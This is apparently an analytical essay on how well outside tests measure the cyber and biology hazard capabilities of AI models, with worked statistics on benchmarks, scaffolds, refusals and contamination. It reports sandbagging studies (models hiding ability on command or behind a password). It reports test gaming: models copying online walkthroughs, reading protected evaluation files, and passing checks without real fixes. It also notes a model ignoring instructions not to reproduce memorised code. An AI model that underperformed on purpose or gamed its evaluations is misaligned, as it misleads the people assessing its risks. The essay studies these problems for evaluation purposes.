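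Hazard benchmarks have the same problem. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) looks at why some people thought GPT-5.5 was as good at hacking as Mythos Preview. One reason was that some evaluators had tested an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. Another was that many of the benchmarks used to compare them were nearly saturated.

Epoch AI combined about 15 cyber benchmarks, including newer and harder ones, into a cyber-only version of its index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

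A test can also be too hard to rank models. Epoch AI lists both Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark at 0% on CyScenarioBench.

An index that keeps adding harder benchmarks can avoid saturation. Epoch AI also fits a curve for each benchmark that gives the expected score for a model with a given Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Where the curve is steep, however, a small error in the ECI can cause a large error in the predicted score.

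The other problem is restricted range, which remains even when no test is saturated. Suppose general scores and hazard scores are linearly related, with a correlation of *r* across all models. Predictions of hazard scores from general scores will typically be wrong by √(1 − r²) standard deviations, or about half a standard deviation when the correlation is 0.875. This error hardly matters in a sample like that of Ren and colleagues, where some models are far better than others.

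Now suppose someone compares only the leading models, whose general scores are much closer together. The prediction error stays the same size, but there is less real variation to predict. If the spread of general scores shrinks to a fraction *u* of what it was, the correlation becomes

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

A correlation of 0.875 falls to 0.41 with a quarter of the original spread, and to 0.18 with a tenth. This formula applies to ordinary correlations, but Ren and colleagues used rank correlations, so the figures only illustrate the size of the effect.

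The models in one of Epoch AI's datasets run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and almost any test would rank those two correctly. Epoch AI warns in *Benchmark scores are well correlated* that this wide range helps explain some of the high correlations it found, even on benchmarks where current models differ. People assessing Grok 4.6 want to know how it compares at biology with GPT-5.6 Sol or Kimi K3, and a correlation calculated across such a wide range of models is a poor guide to that.

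### What extra training did to GLM-5.3

Even a perfect general test could fail to predict biology or cyber capability if a developer trained a model heavily in one area. GLM-5.3 is a useful case because it has the same base model as GLM-5.2, so all the differences between them come from post-training. The table uses results from Z.ai's card. The last column converts each gain to points on CAISI's scale, which makes gains on easy and hard tests easier to compare.

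| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Gain in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HLE with tools (academic questions) | 54.7% | 62.5% | 56 |
| CyberGym (triggering known flaws) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83 |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 46.2% | 66.9% | 149 |
| ExploitBench (building exploits) | 24.4% | 54.4% | 227 |
| ExploitGym, six-hour limit (building exploits) | 39 of 869 tasks | 130 of 869 tasks | 229 |
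| Terminal-Bench 3.0 (long command-line tasks) | 4.6% | 28.3% | 365 |

Between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, exploit skill grew about four times as much as performance on academic questions. An outsider who tracked only GPQA would have missed almost all of this change. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives GLM-5.3's GPQA score as 91.7%, and Z.ai had reported 91.2% for GLM-5.2. Terminal-Bench 3.0 scores rose even more than exploit skill, so an outsider who followed difficult coding tests would at least have known that something important had changed.

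Z.ai writes that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected" as it scaled up post-training, and it calls the capability emergent. This can be consistent with the cyber practice that Axios reported, even though "emergent" could suggest that nobody aimed for the capability. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that Z.ai rewarded the model for finding flaws, and that the model's ability to exploit them improved more than Z.ai intended.

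The table is consistent with this explanation, since the gains on the two exploit benchmarks are much larger than the gain on CyberGym. But the comparison probably understates progress on CyberGym. Epoch AI found that about 5% of CyberGym's task descriptions aren't specific enough, and it suspects that the benchmark is essentially saturated.

Models with similar general scores can have very different cyber scores. GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 both got 60 points on the Intelligence Index that Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, published in August. Their coding scores on DeepSWE were also close, at 66.9% for GLM-5.3 and 67.5% for Kimi K3. But on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Kimi K3 scored 32.2%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which got 61 points on the index, scored 76.5% on ExploitBench.

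Grok 4.6 also scores 61 on that index. Based on these three models, its ExploitBench score could be anywhere from about 30% to nearly 80%. Kimi K3, at the bottom of that range, never achieved arbitrary code execution, while the leading US models, near the top, often did. Given its general score, Grok 4.6 probably has some skill at building exploits, but we can't tell from that score whether it can achieve arbitrary code execution, the part that matters most to an attacker.

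Kimi K3's weakness at exploits has several possible explanations. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, thinks the model has some brittleness that suggests "benchmaxxing", meaning that Moonshot may have tuned it to popular benchmarks at the expense of other abilities. If so, its general scores overstate its ability. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that the cause may be distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one. Distillation might pass on general skills better than exploit skills, because the stronger model's safeguards would block many requests for exploits. The published evidence is consistent with both explanations, and with the simpler one that Moonshot trained the model less on cyber tasks.

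### Removing biology from the training data

Developers can also make a model worse at one subject while leaving its other abilities intact, for example by removing documents about hazardous biology before training or by using unlearning afterwards. The strong correlation that Ren and colleagues found probably depends on the fact that most developers of those models hadn't tried to suppress this knowledge.

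In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, filtering text related to biological threats out of the training data for some of them. The filtered models knew much less about the subject, and the researchers observed no loss of unrelated abilities. Two models can therefore have the same general scores and very different knowledge of hazardous biology. The filtered models could still use such information when it was in the prompt, so a low score on a closed-book quiz doesn't show what a model could do with a search tool. The models were very small by current standards, and filtering might work less well on larger ones.

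Filtering training data probably works better for biology than for cyber. A developer can remove most papers on dangerous viruses without making the model much worse at the work customers pay for, but hacking draws on the same knowledge of code and networks as ordinary programming.

Outsiders usually don't know what was in an undocumented model's training data. A company that had filtered out hazardous biology would have a good reason to advertise it, so silence is weak evidence that it didn't filter. Silence is less informative about cyber training. Companies want better coding agents, and the training that produces them can also make a model better at building exploits, as it apparently did for GLM-5.3. If a developer has trained a model heavily for long coding tasks, an estimate of its cyber capability based on general knowledge scores is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

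## How much capability do outside tests miss?

Published scores for GLM-5.2 on CyberGym range from 37% to 85%. The tests differed mainly in how many tokens the model could use and what software surrounded it. A developer that wants to know the worst its model can do will raise the token limit and improve the software. It can also write better prompts, let the model retry, switch off safeguards or train the model further on the hazardous task. Most outsiders do little of this, so their scores may be too low, by an amount that depends on which steps they skipped.

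### What a larger budget did to two models

SaferAI ran GLM-5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 101 CyberGym tasks with a budget of 2 million tokens and again with 50 million, according to press coverage of its report.

| Budget | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Gap in percentage points | Ratio of the odds of success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 million tokens | 36.6% | 55.4% | 18.8 | 2.15 |
| 50 million tokens | 76.2% | 88.1% | 11.9 | 2.31 |

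More tokens help because a CyberGym task involves a lot of trial and error. The model reads the code, runs the program with an input that might trigger the flaw, and tries another input if nothing crashes. If it runs out of tokens, it fails the task, even if the next input would have worked.

When both models get more tokens, GPT-5.5's lead over GLM-5.2 shrinks in percentage points, partly because GPT-5.5 has little room left to improve. The ratio of their odds of solving a task doesn't have this ceiling, and it hardly changes. At 2 million tokens, GPT-5.5's odds were 0.554 / 0.446 = 1.24 to 1 and GLM-5.2's were 0.366 / 0.634 = 0.58 to 1, which gives the ratio of 2.15. At 50 million tokens, both models' odds were between five and six times higher.

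The extra tokens raised each model's score by about 300 points on CAISI's scale, where 400 points multiply the odds by ten, but widened the gap between the models only from 133 points to 146.

With only 101 tasks, each score has a standard error of 3 to 5 percentage points. The 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from about 1.2 to 3.8 at the small budget and from about 1.1 to 4.9 at the large one. So GPT-5.5 is probably better at these tasks, but SaferAI could not have detected a halving or doubling of the true ratio between the two budgets. The difference in scores between budgets, at 33 to 40 points, is much too large to be due to chance.

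Faulty tasks could also hide a change. Epoch AI found 5% of CyberGym descriptions too vague. If a similar share of the 101 tasks, about five, were impossible, the odds ratio on the other 96 would have risen from 2.2 to 3.1, meaning the larger budget helped GPT-5.5 more. That rise is still within the sampling error.

AISI's results fit the main conclusion, since its closest matches also stayed the same at 50 million tokens per task. Two organisations using different tasks therefore found that a larger token budget barely changed the ranking, at least for the few models they compared.

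This is reassuring only when every model gets the same token budget. If an outsider ran GLM-5.2 with 2 million tokens and compared its 36.6% with a published score of 88.1% for GPT-5.5 at 50 million, the apparent gap would be about 440 points, three times the gap at equal budgets. If the budgets were swapped, GLM-5.2 would score 21 percentage points higher than GPT-5.5. Anyone who compares their own low-token run with a score from a developer's system card risks overstating the gap, as in the first case.

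### Scaffolds and prompts

Scaffolds can change how models rank more than budgets do. Z.ai reported CyberGym scores of 68.7% for GLM-5.1 and 77.2% for GLM-5.2. In Tencent's multi-agent security system, the same models scored 84.0% and 84.8%. The system raised GLM-5.1 by about 150 points on CAISI's scale and GLM-5.2 by about 90, which nearly erased the difference between them.

GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym in Z.ai's own tests, so Tencent's software raised GLM-5.1's score by about as much as Z.ai gained by releasing two better models. This comparison may overstate the software's relative benefit, because scores in the mid-80s could be near the maximum that CyberGym's flawed tasks allow. The result also comes from a company testing its own product.

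A second company, Semgrep, found a large scaffold effect on a different task. In its test of finding vulnerabilities, set-ups built on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, scored 28% and 37%, while Semgrep's purpose-built pipeline scored between 53% and 61%, according to eWeek. Semgrep has an interest in making its pipeline look good, and part of the difference may come from the models inside each set-up. But even half of that difference would be larger than the gap between many pairs of leading models.

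A prompt can also affect scores through formatting alone. Z.ai's formatting prompt contains no mathematics, but CAISI's mathematics scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. On SMT 2025, one of the tests, GLM-5.2 scored 97.8%, second among the five models in CAISI's table. If GLM-5.2 alone had lost 5 points because of formatting, it would have come last.

CAISI measured this effect only on mathematics, so it would be wrong to add 5 or 10% to GLM-5.2's cyber scores. The example does show that a score with a small standard error can still be inaccurate. CAISI's standard error on SMT 2025 was 1 point for GLM-5.2, but a missing prompt could have caused an error several times larger, and running more questions wouldn't have reduced it.

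AISI, the British institute, acknowledges that its set-up "likely slightly underestimates open weight models' maximum capability", because it didn't look for prompts, tools or settings that suited them. If the closed models came closer to their full ability in the same set-up, the open models' true lag is somewhat shorter than the four to seven months AISI reported.

AISI judged the shortfall to be slight but published no measurement of it. That seems plausible for its narrow tasks, where a budget 20 times larger did not change the comparison. It is less certain for whole attacks on simulated networks, where a better scaffold might have kept GLM-5.2 from stalling.

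### OpenAI's attempt to find the worst case

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model in years. Anyone with the weights could train the model further, so OpenAI couldn't rely on the released model's refusals to estimate the risk. Before release, its researchers trained the model further themselves and described the results in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

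OpenAI imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, good training methods and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to build a model like gpt-oss-120b from scratch. It then trained gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two gpt-oss models, in two ways. The first made the model stop refusing harmful requests. The second was meant to make it as capable as possible, with web browsing for biology and practice on capture-the-flag problems for cyber.

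For comparison, they used o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged below its "High" danger threshold in both fields. In the biology tests, they used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse. They also tested three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, without extra training.

#### Biology

The largest change was on a set of long-answer questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model scored zero because it refused them all. After the extra training, it scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%. An outsider who took the released model's zero at face value would have underestimated what the model knew.

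Other biology tests changed less, since most contain harmless-looking questions that the released model already answered. The trained model did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, despite extra training on that skill. It scored one point above o3 on a test of tacit knowledge and below o3 on every other test that OpenAI ran in-house. On four tests from SecureBio, its average was about the same as o3's and 3 to 5 points above that of DeepSeek R1 with browsing.

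OpenAI attributes most of the biology gains to removing refusals and adding the browsing tool. So if an undocumented open-weight model rarely refuses, as was the case with GLM-5.2 on SaferAI's biology tasks, a tester who adds a search tool may already see much of the capability a determined attacker could get. A closed-book quiz on a model that often refuses would miss a lot more.

The researchers also considered whether restoring missing biology knowledge would make gpt-oss more capable. OpenAI had roughly halved the biology text in several of the model's training datasets. But gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model with similar general ability and the full amount of biology data. Adding the text back would therefore probably not have helped an attacker quickly, though the researchers didn't try it.

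#### Cyber

The score on the hardest, professional-level problems rose slightly after training on 264 capture-the-flag problems, but the difference was within the margin of error. Both versions of gpt-oss still scored below o3. Every model scored zero on five simulated networks unless it received hints.

The released model had never refused a cyber task, so there were no refusals to remove. Browsing didn't help much. The trained model didn't try to browse in 74% of its attempts, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%. Most failures came from poor general skills. For example, the model wasted time on slow commands or gave up on a promising approach. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively in these skills, which may be why a few more weeks of the usual techniques added so little. The researchers also tried training on successful solutions from another model and letting gpt-oss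 choose between several next steps. Neither raised the score by more than four percentage points.

GLM-5.3 is strong evidence that a default run can miss much of an open-weight model's cyber ability. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that Z.ai made the model solely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2, and by Z.ai's figures this more than doubled the ExploitBench score. CAISI's July test of GLM-5.2 fairly measured the model that people could download then, but it was a poor guide to what the same model could do after further training by August.

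The two cases differ in several ways. Z.ai improved the model's general coding and agentic work, where gpt-oss kept failing, and its cyber training probably went well beyond 264 puzzles. GLM-5.2 may also have had more unused potential. It is hard to say whether Z.ai drew out an ability that GLM-5.2 already had or taught it a new one, but this makes little difference to someone worried about what the weights make possible. It does matter that few attackers have the resources for such training that Z.ai has as a large developer with its own training software.

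#### How to read the scores of the other open models

OpenAI compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models to decide whether releasing it would add to the danger from models that people could already download. The researchers concluded that it might add a little in biology but wouldn't advance the frontier. They admit that they underestimated the other models, because they didn't train those models or give them the same tools as gpt-oss.

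This error makes OpenAI's decision safer, because it makes gpt-oss seem to add more capability than it does. If a rival without special training matches a specially trained gpt-oss, the rival is at least as capable. But the scores are only a minimum for what DeepSeek R1 or Kimi K2 could do. No published study seems to have given a Chinese open-weight model the special training that OpenAI gave gpt-oss.

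### When more attempts help

The usual formula for at least one success in *k* attempts, 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, assumes that the attempts are independent. In practice they aren't, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. OpenAI's researchers therefore fitted a different curve to gpt-oss's results on the professional problems:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^α).

When α is 1, this is the ordinary formula. A smaller α means that attempts resemble each other more, so each new one adds less. With α = 1, a model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 45 attempts. With α = 0.5, the 45 attempts are equivalent to only about seven independent ones, and the chance falls to 29%.

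The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of the professional set. Someone searching open-source code for flaws on their own computer might afford that many. On a live network, hundreds of failed attacks would probably attract attention. A low price per attempt, such as DeepSeek V4-Pro's, therefore helps someone hunting for flaws more than someone trying to break into a company unnoticed.

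Extra attempts also help only if the user can tell which one succeeded. In a hacking puzzle, finding the flag confirms success, but a person asking for help with an experiment gets several plausible answers and may not know which is right. The researchers tried taking the most common of several answers, which doesn't help when a model usually gives the same wrong answer, and found no improvement on two biology tests.

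### When a low score is a refusal

The Next Web reported that Claude Opus 4.7's refusals kept SaferAI from finishing its cyber benchmark. If SaferAI had counted every refusal as a failure, GLM-5.2 would have appeared far more capable than Opus 4.7, but Opus 4.7's score would have reflected its refusals rather than its ability.

Refusals can be handled by calculating limits on what the model might have scored. If it refuses a share *r* of the questions and answers a share *a* of the rest correctly, then its score without refusals would lie between

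(1 − *r*)*a* and (1 − *r*)*a* + *r*.

A model's score without refusals would lie between a lower limit, which assumes it would have got every refused question wrong, and an upper limit, which assumes it would have got them all right. Reflection's model, Beam, refused only 4.9% of the World-Class Biology questions, so its range is about 38% to 43%, which is narrow enough to be useful. If a model refuses half the questions, the range is 50 percentage points wide, and if it refuses all of them, the range is 0 to 100%.

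The only good solution is to test a version that doesn't refuse. OpenAI supplied one for SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), which covers OpenAI's flagship model, released on 17 November. SecureBio received several variants of the model. Some had the full safeguards that customers would get. One had its biology filters switched off but kept its trained refusals. Another, which OpenAI calls "railfree" and didn't release, had neither the filters nor the trained refusals.

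On one task, an AI agent tries to get past the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. The versions with full safeguards refused every time. The railfree version of GPT-6.2 Astra scored 69.8%, slightly below the 72.8% that GPT-6 Astra scored without safeguards. An ordinary customer running this test would have seen only refusals, and so could not have told GPT-6.2 Astra from a model that knew nothing about the subject.

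Even with the filters off, a model can still refuse requests because of its training. The first variant without filters refused only 2.1% of requests on that task. SecureBio reported this to OpenAI as a weakness in the safeguards, and OpenAI sent an updated variant, also without filters, that refused all of them. CAISI had this intermediate access to the leading American models, with the filters off but the trained refusals still in place. Tests run this way measure capability well only if those refusals are rare.

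Even the 2.1% understates how often the first variant held back. SecureBio found that it sometimes replaced the dangerous input with a harmless one and kept helping. Such an answer is neither a refusal nor an attempt at the task as set, so a grader who checks only for refusals and correct results could record it as a lack of skill.

On VCT, the virology troubleshooting test, safeguards made hardly any difference to scores once SecureBio left out the refused questions. All four GPT-6.2 Astra variants on its chart scored between about 59% and 62%, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6%. Safeguards therefore hide much more capability on some tests than on others. Questions about ordinary laboratory troubleshooting may give a fair result even with safeguards on, but a safeguarded model refuses tasks closer to making a weapon, and those would be more informative.

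SecureBio also had help that most outsiders lack, because OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance out of the model. SecureBio decided which methods to use. In another test, in which an agent has to rebuild published AI tools for biology from the scientific papers, the railfree version scored between 77.9% and 106.6%, depending on the task. A score above 100% means it beat the published tool. Nobody outside xAI has published comparable tests of Grok without safeguards, so a poor result from the public version on a sensitive biology task would be weak evidence of what Grok can do.

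### Could a model underperform on purpose?

A model could also give wrong answers to questions it could answer correctly, which is harder to notice than a refusal. Researchers call this sandbagging. *AI Sandbagging* (van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus could do it selectively. When instructed to, they did worse on tests of dangerous knowledge but about as well as usual on tests of harmless knowledge.

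The researchers also trained models to hide particular knowledge unless the prompt contained a password. Without it, the models did badly on WMDP, the quiz on weapons-related knowledge, although the researchers hadn't trained them on its questions. In principle, a developer could do the same to a model before releasing it. An outsider who ran WMDP without the password would get a low score and see nothing obviously wrong.

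*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, describes a test of whether outsiders can detect models that hide their ability. One team trained some of five models to underperform, and a second team couldn't reliably tell which ones. Better prompts didn't reliably restore the hidden ability, but a little further training did, even with a single correct example of the task.

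Because GLM-5.2's weights are open, testers can train it briefly and see whether its score jumps, which customers using a closed model usually can't do. But a jump wouldn't prove that the model had been scoring low on purpose, because the same training sometimes raised the scores of the models that hadn't been.

In both studies, the models underperformed because people had told or trained them to. Neither study is evidence that undocumented models sandbag, and nobody appears to have shown that one does. Kimi K3's exploit scores are low for a model with such good coding scores. Selective sandbagging would produce that pattern, but so would less cyber training, which is a much more ordinary explanation. For now, an outside test is more likely to miss capability because of a small token budget or a weak scaffold than because of sandbagging.

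### Developers can miss capability too

A well-funded outsider can match or beat the developer's own results when testing an open-weight model's cyber capability. Developers have better access than outsiders, but they don't necessarily make good use of it. On CyberGym, Tencent scored 15 points higher with GLM-5.1 than Z.ai had reported. SaferAI, using 50 million tokens, scored 76.2% with GLM-5.2, almost the same as Z.ai's 77.2%, though it ran only a small sample of the tasks.

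OpenAI's researchers give several reasons why their own worst-case estimate may be too low. They had little training data, and none of it involved finding previously unknown flaws in real software. Their scaffolds were simple, although other researchers had already found that systems that split work between agents can do better. So even an estimate from a developer that spent heavily to find the maximum is a lower limit.

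Most developers also have less incentive to find high scores on hazard tests than on coding tests. Good coding results attract customers, so companies try hard to get them, but a high score on a biological or cyber hazard can delay a release or make it more expensive. When Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights, it also limited early access to selected security partners, according to Axios. A company that wants to avoid such delays and restrictions has a reason to stop testing once its model scores below the threshold.

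Outside testers also have little time. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, gave OpenAI its first findings four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. People who download an open-weight model have no deadline. Tencent published its score of 84.8% for GLM-5.2 a month after the model came out, and anyone with a better scaffold can still try to beat that score.

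## When do outside tests overstate capability?

A model may score higher than its ability warrants, for instance because it has seen the answers. People can also read too much into an accurate score. Both problems have come up in tests of Z.ai's models.

### Answers that leak

Developers train large models on text and code from the public internet, which is also where many benchmarks and their answers are. Suppose a model has memorised a share *c* of a test's answers and would get a share *a* of the other questions right. Then

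score = *c* + (1 − *c*)*a*.

If two models have each memorised a fifth of a test's answers, one that would otherwise have scored 30% will score 44%, and one that would otherwise have scored 80% will score 84%. The gap between them shrinks from 50 points to 40. So even contamination that affects every model equally can make an undocumented model look closer to the frontier than it is.

A model can also find answers during the test, which CAISI calls solution contamination. This can happen even if the developer finished training the model before the benchmark existed. In November 2025, CAISI reported from a search of its own test records that OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 had solved a few of Cybench's hacking puzzles by looking up walkthroughs online, sometimes copying the flag (the string that proves a puzzle is solved). Some models also got credit they hadn't earned on CVE-Bench, which requires a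 model to attack a server through a particular known flaw. They caused the required effect on the server without using that flaw.

These cases were too rare to change most scores much. On SWE-Bench Verified, o4-mini passed five of 498 tasks with code that satisfied the tests without properly fixing the software problem, which raised its score by about one percentage point. CAISI also found no DeepSeek model looking up Cybench answers, so cheating on that benchmark would have made DeepSeek seem further behind the American models.

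Newer models may cheat more on tests. Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026) notes that Z.ai reported more cheating by GLM-5.2 than by GLM-5.1 during training. GLM-5.2 would read protected evaluation files or download reference solutions, and Z.ai built a guard to stop it. Outside testers who give such a model internet access need to check the logs for cheating as well as read the scores.

### GLM-5.3's memory for open-source code

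A model without internet access can still use what it remembers from training. For a review published in October 2026, Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. A model that remembers the original code can find a planted flaw by comparing the two versions.

Irregular used an AI agent to help it review the transcripts. Code that GLM-5.3 had reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs it examined, Pogorelec reports. That doesn't mean 80% of the successes were fake. If a share *f* of those runs would have failed without the remembered code, the share of successes that would remain is

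1 − 0.8*f*.

This is 20% if memory was essential every time, and 60% if it was essential half the time. Irregular found that memory sometimes gave the model an early clue and sometimes only supported a conclusion it had already reached, so *f* is probably well below 1. A tester could estimate *f* by planting similar flaws in unpublished code and seeing how far the success rate falls.

In separate tests, Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce memorised code, but the model repeatedly did so word for word while producing correct answers.

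The finding matters most for claims that GLM-5.3 can discover unknown flaws. An unknown flaw is normally already in the public code, so the model would have memorized the flawed version and would have no correct version to compare it with. Success on planted flaws therefore probably overstates this ability. But memorization could help a real attacker whose target runs old software, because a model that has memorized the corrected code could detect what the old version lacks. It would still have to work out why the difference matters.

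Irregular has seen closed models do this too, so the behavior may affect GLM-5.3's rank less than its absolute score. The finding also doesn't invalidate GLM-5.3's completed attacks on simulated networks, because those were separate tests.

Other cyber benchmarks also use public code. On CyberGym, a model that remembers the fix could know where to look. ExploitBench gives every model the fix, so remembering it is no advantage, but remembering a published exploit might be.

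### Tuning and choosing the tests

A developer can also raise a score without any leak by training the model on tasks that resemble a popular benchmark. Some of the improvement will be real skill, and some may apply only to tasks in that format. An outsider can't tell from the score alone how much of the improvement is real skill.

Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 on cyber tasks. According to Z.ai's figures, reported by Axios, the model scored higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym but lower than both on ExploitBench. The training could have suited CyberGym particularly well, but the same pattern could appear if CyberGym is nearly saturated, so the scores are only weak evidence of tuning to CyberGym.

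Choosing which results to publish can have a similar effect. Suppose two models are equally good on average, but the difference between their scores varies from benchmark to benchmark with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the developer of one model ran 20 benchmarks and published only the ten most favorable to it, that model would show an average lead of about 4 points, even though every score was accurate. CAISI guards against this by committing to its benchmarks before it sees the results.

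### Do models do worse on private tests?

If contamination or tuning is inflating public scores, models should do worse on questions their developers have never seen. CAISI uses two tests of this kind. PortBench is its own unpublished software test, and ARC-AGI-2 consists of abstract puzzles, including a "semi-private" set that only a few outside parties may have seen. The table combines CAISI's July assessment of GLM-5.2 with its May evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. The scores for Claude Opus 4.6 also come from the May evaluation.

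| Benchmark | Questions | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.6 | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA Diamond | Public | 91% | 91% | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Public | 87% | 79% | 75% | 74% |
| CTF-Archive | Public | 48% | 46% | 39% | 32% (partly estimated) |
| PortBench | Private | 61% | 60% | 42% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Semi-private | Not reported | 63% | Not reported | 46% |

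Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI measured 75.3% for GLM-5.2 and 87.1% for Opus 4.8 on the public SWE-Bench Verified test, and 41.7% and 60.7% on the private PortBench test. Z.ai's claim was too generous on both tests, at least in CAISI's set-up. The gap in percentage points is wider on PortBench, but on CAISI's scale the two gaps are nearly equal, at about 138 points on the public test and 134 on the private one, so this comparison gives no sign that GLM-5.2 had memorised the public test.

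The comparison with the older Opus 4.6 is more suspicious. GLM-5.2 trailed it by about 37 points on SWE-Bench Verified but by about 129 on PortBench. The difference between those gaps is a little under two standard errors, assuming Opus 4.6's errors were about the same size as Opus 4.8's. If this is evidence against Z.ai, the same reasoning would also count against Anthropic, whose models gained eight percentage points on the public test but less than one on the private test between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8.

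In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old at the time. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. V4 Pro nearly matched Opus 4.6 on GPQA and trailed it by 5 percentage points on SWE-Bench Verified, but it trailed by 16 and 17 points on the two private tests.

That pattern is consistent with contamination, but V4 Pro also trailed by 14 points on CTF-Archive, a public benchmark that DeepSeek hadn't included in its report. PortBench and CTF-Archive, unlike GPQA, both require long work with tools. The kind of task and DeepSeek's choice of tests may therefore explain as much of the discrepancy as the tests being private does.

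CAISI's December 2025 evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking supports the same conclusion. The model was within about 3 percentage points of GPT-5 on two public science and knowledge tests, GPQA and MMLU-Pro. But it scored 50.5% to GPT-5's 65.6% on CAISI's partly private version of CVE-Bench, and 40.0% to GPT-5's 73.5% on Cybench, which is entirely public. GPT-5 may have looked up a few of the Cybench answers, but even three problems out of 40 would account for only 7.5 points of the 33.5-point gap.

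Together, these results are good evidence that developers' own comparisons made the Chinese models look several months more advanced than CAISI's tests did. They are much weaker evidence that the models had memorised answers.

### A private hacking test that favoured GLM-5.1

Some private tests have supported a Chinese model's public scores. In *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, the security researcher Lebovic (2026) used ten scenarios based on flaws that he and his colleagues had found, including one that let them take over accounts at a large American bank. A model gets a perfect score only if it finds and exploits the flaw without help. The flaws aren't public, so a model can't have memorised them.

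GLM-5.1 did better than Opus 4.6 on this test, as it had on many public benchmarks. Lebovic was responding partly to a White House memorandum's claim that models distilled from American ones can seem comparable on selected benchmarks without matching the originals' full performance. He thinks this was true until a few months earlier. The large Qwen 3.5 model is an example from his own results, since it had good public scores but did very badly on his test. In *DeepSeek v4 thinks different* (Lebovic, 2026), he found DeepSeek V4 Pro weaker than GLM-5.1 when each worked alone.

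Ten scenarios are too few to rank models precisely, and Lebovic warns that they don't represent the full range of a model's abilities. But the scenarios are real flaws in real systems, so the results are hard to dismiss. They show that Chinese models' public scores aren't always inflated, and the Qwen result shows why a tester has to check each model separately.

### How GLM-5.2 came to "match" Mythos

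In June 2026, an accurate result on one kind of flaw turned into a claim about hacking in general. Semgrep tested how well models find insecure direct object references (IDORs), where a program retrieves a record by its identifier without checking whether the user may see it. Changing a number in a web address might then bring up someone else's data.

Semgrep scored each model with F1, which combines precision (the share of reported flaws that are real) and recall (the share of real flaws that the model finds):

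F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

GLM-5.2 scored 39%. Claude Code scored 37% with Opus 4.6 and 28% in an entry that Semgrep labels "Opus 4.8/4.7". Semgrep also gives a single figure of 32% for Claude Code in its text, roughly the average of the two.

GLM-5.2 ran in a simple scaffold with a prompt that suggested how to search, while the Claude models ran inside Anthropic's coding tool. Semgrep called the result "one task, one dataset, one run". GPT-5.5 scored only 20%, although CAISI later found it far better than GLM-5.2 at other cyber tasks, so the test probably doesn't measure general cyber ability.

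Semgrep titled its post "We have Mythos at Home", but hadn't tested any Mythos model. Three days later, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) described GLM-5.2 as on par with leading American models in tests by Semgrep and Graphistry. Hindustan Times' *Chinese AI company Z.ai targets Anthropic's Claude Mythos* cited Semgrep's test to report that GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Mythos-class model in cybersecurity. It also wrongly gave the 32% as Opus 4.6's score, which made GLM-5.2's lead look like seven points instead of two.

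Some outlets overreached, but eWeek's more cautious article of 29 June also gave Graphistry's figures, which were 28 of 59 challenges for GLM-5.2 and 35 for Claude Opus in Graphistry's own scaffold. With so few challenges, that difference is only about 1.3 standard errors.

CAISI's July assessment put GLM-5.2 near Opus 4.6 in cyber capability and well behind Mythos Preview. This fits Semgrep's results of 39% and 37% fairly well. But it contradicts the claim that, because GLM-5.2 can find one type of flaw, it matches Mythos Preview, which Semgrep never tested.

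In *Grounded or Gamed?* (2026), Semgrep then checked whether the models were finding flaws by superficial pattern-matching. It ran each model five times on the hardest of its code repositories. When Semgrep fixed a flaw that a model had reported, the model stopped reporting it, whereas a model reciting a remembered list would be expected to keep reporting it. The models also still reported most of the flaws after Semgrep renamed the variables. Semgrep concluded that none of the models was gaming the benchmark.

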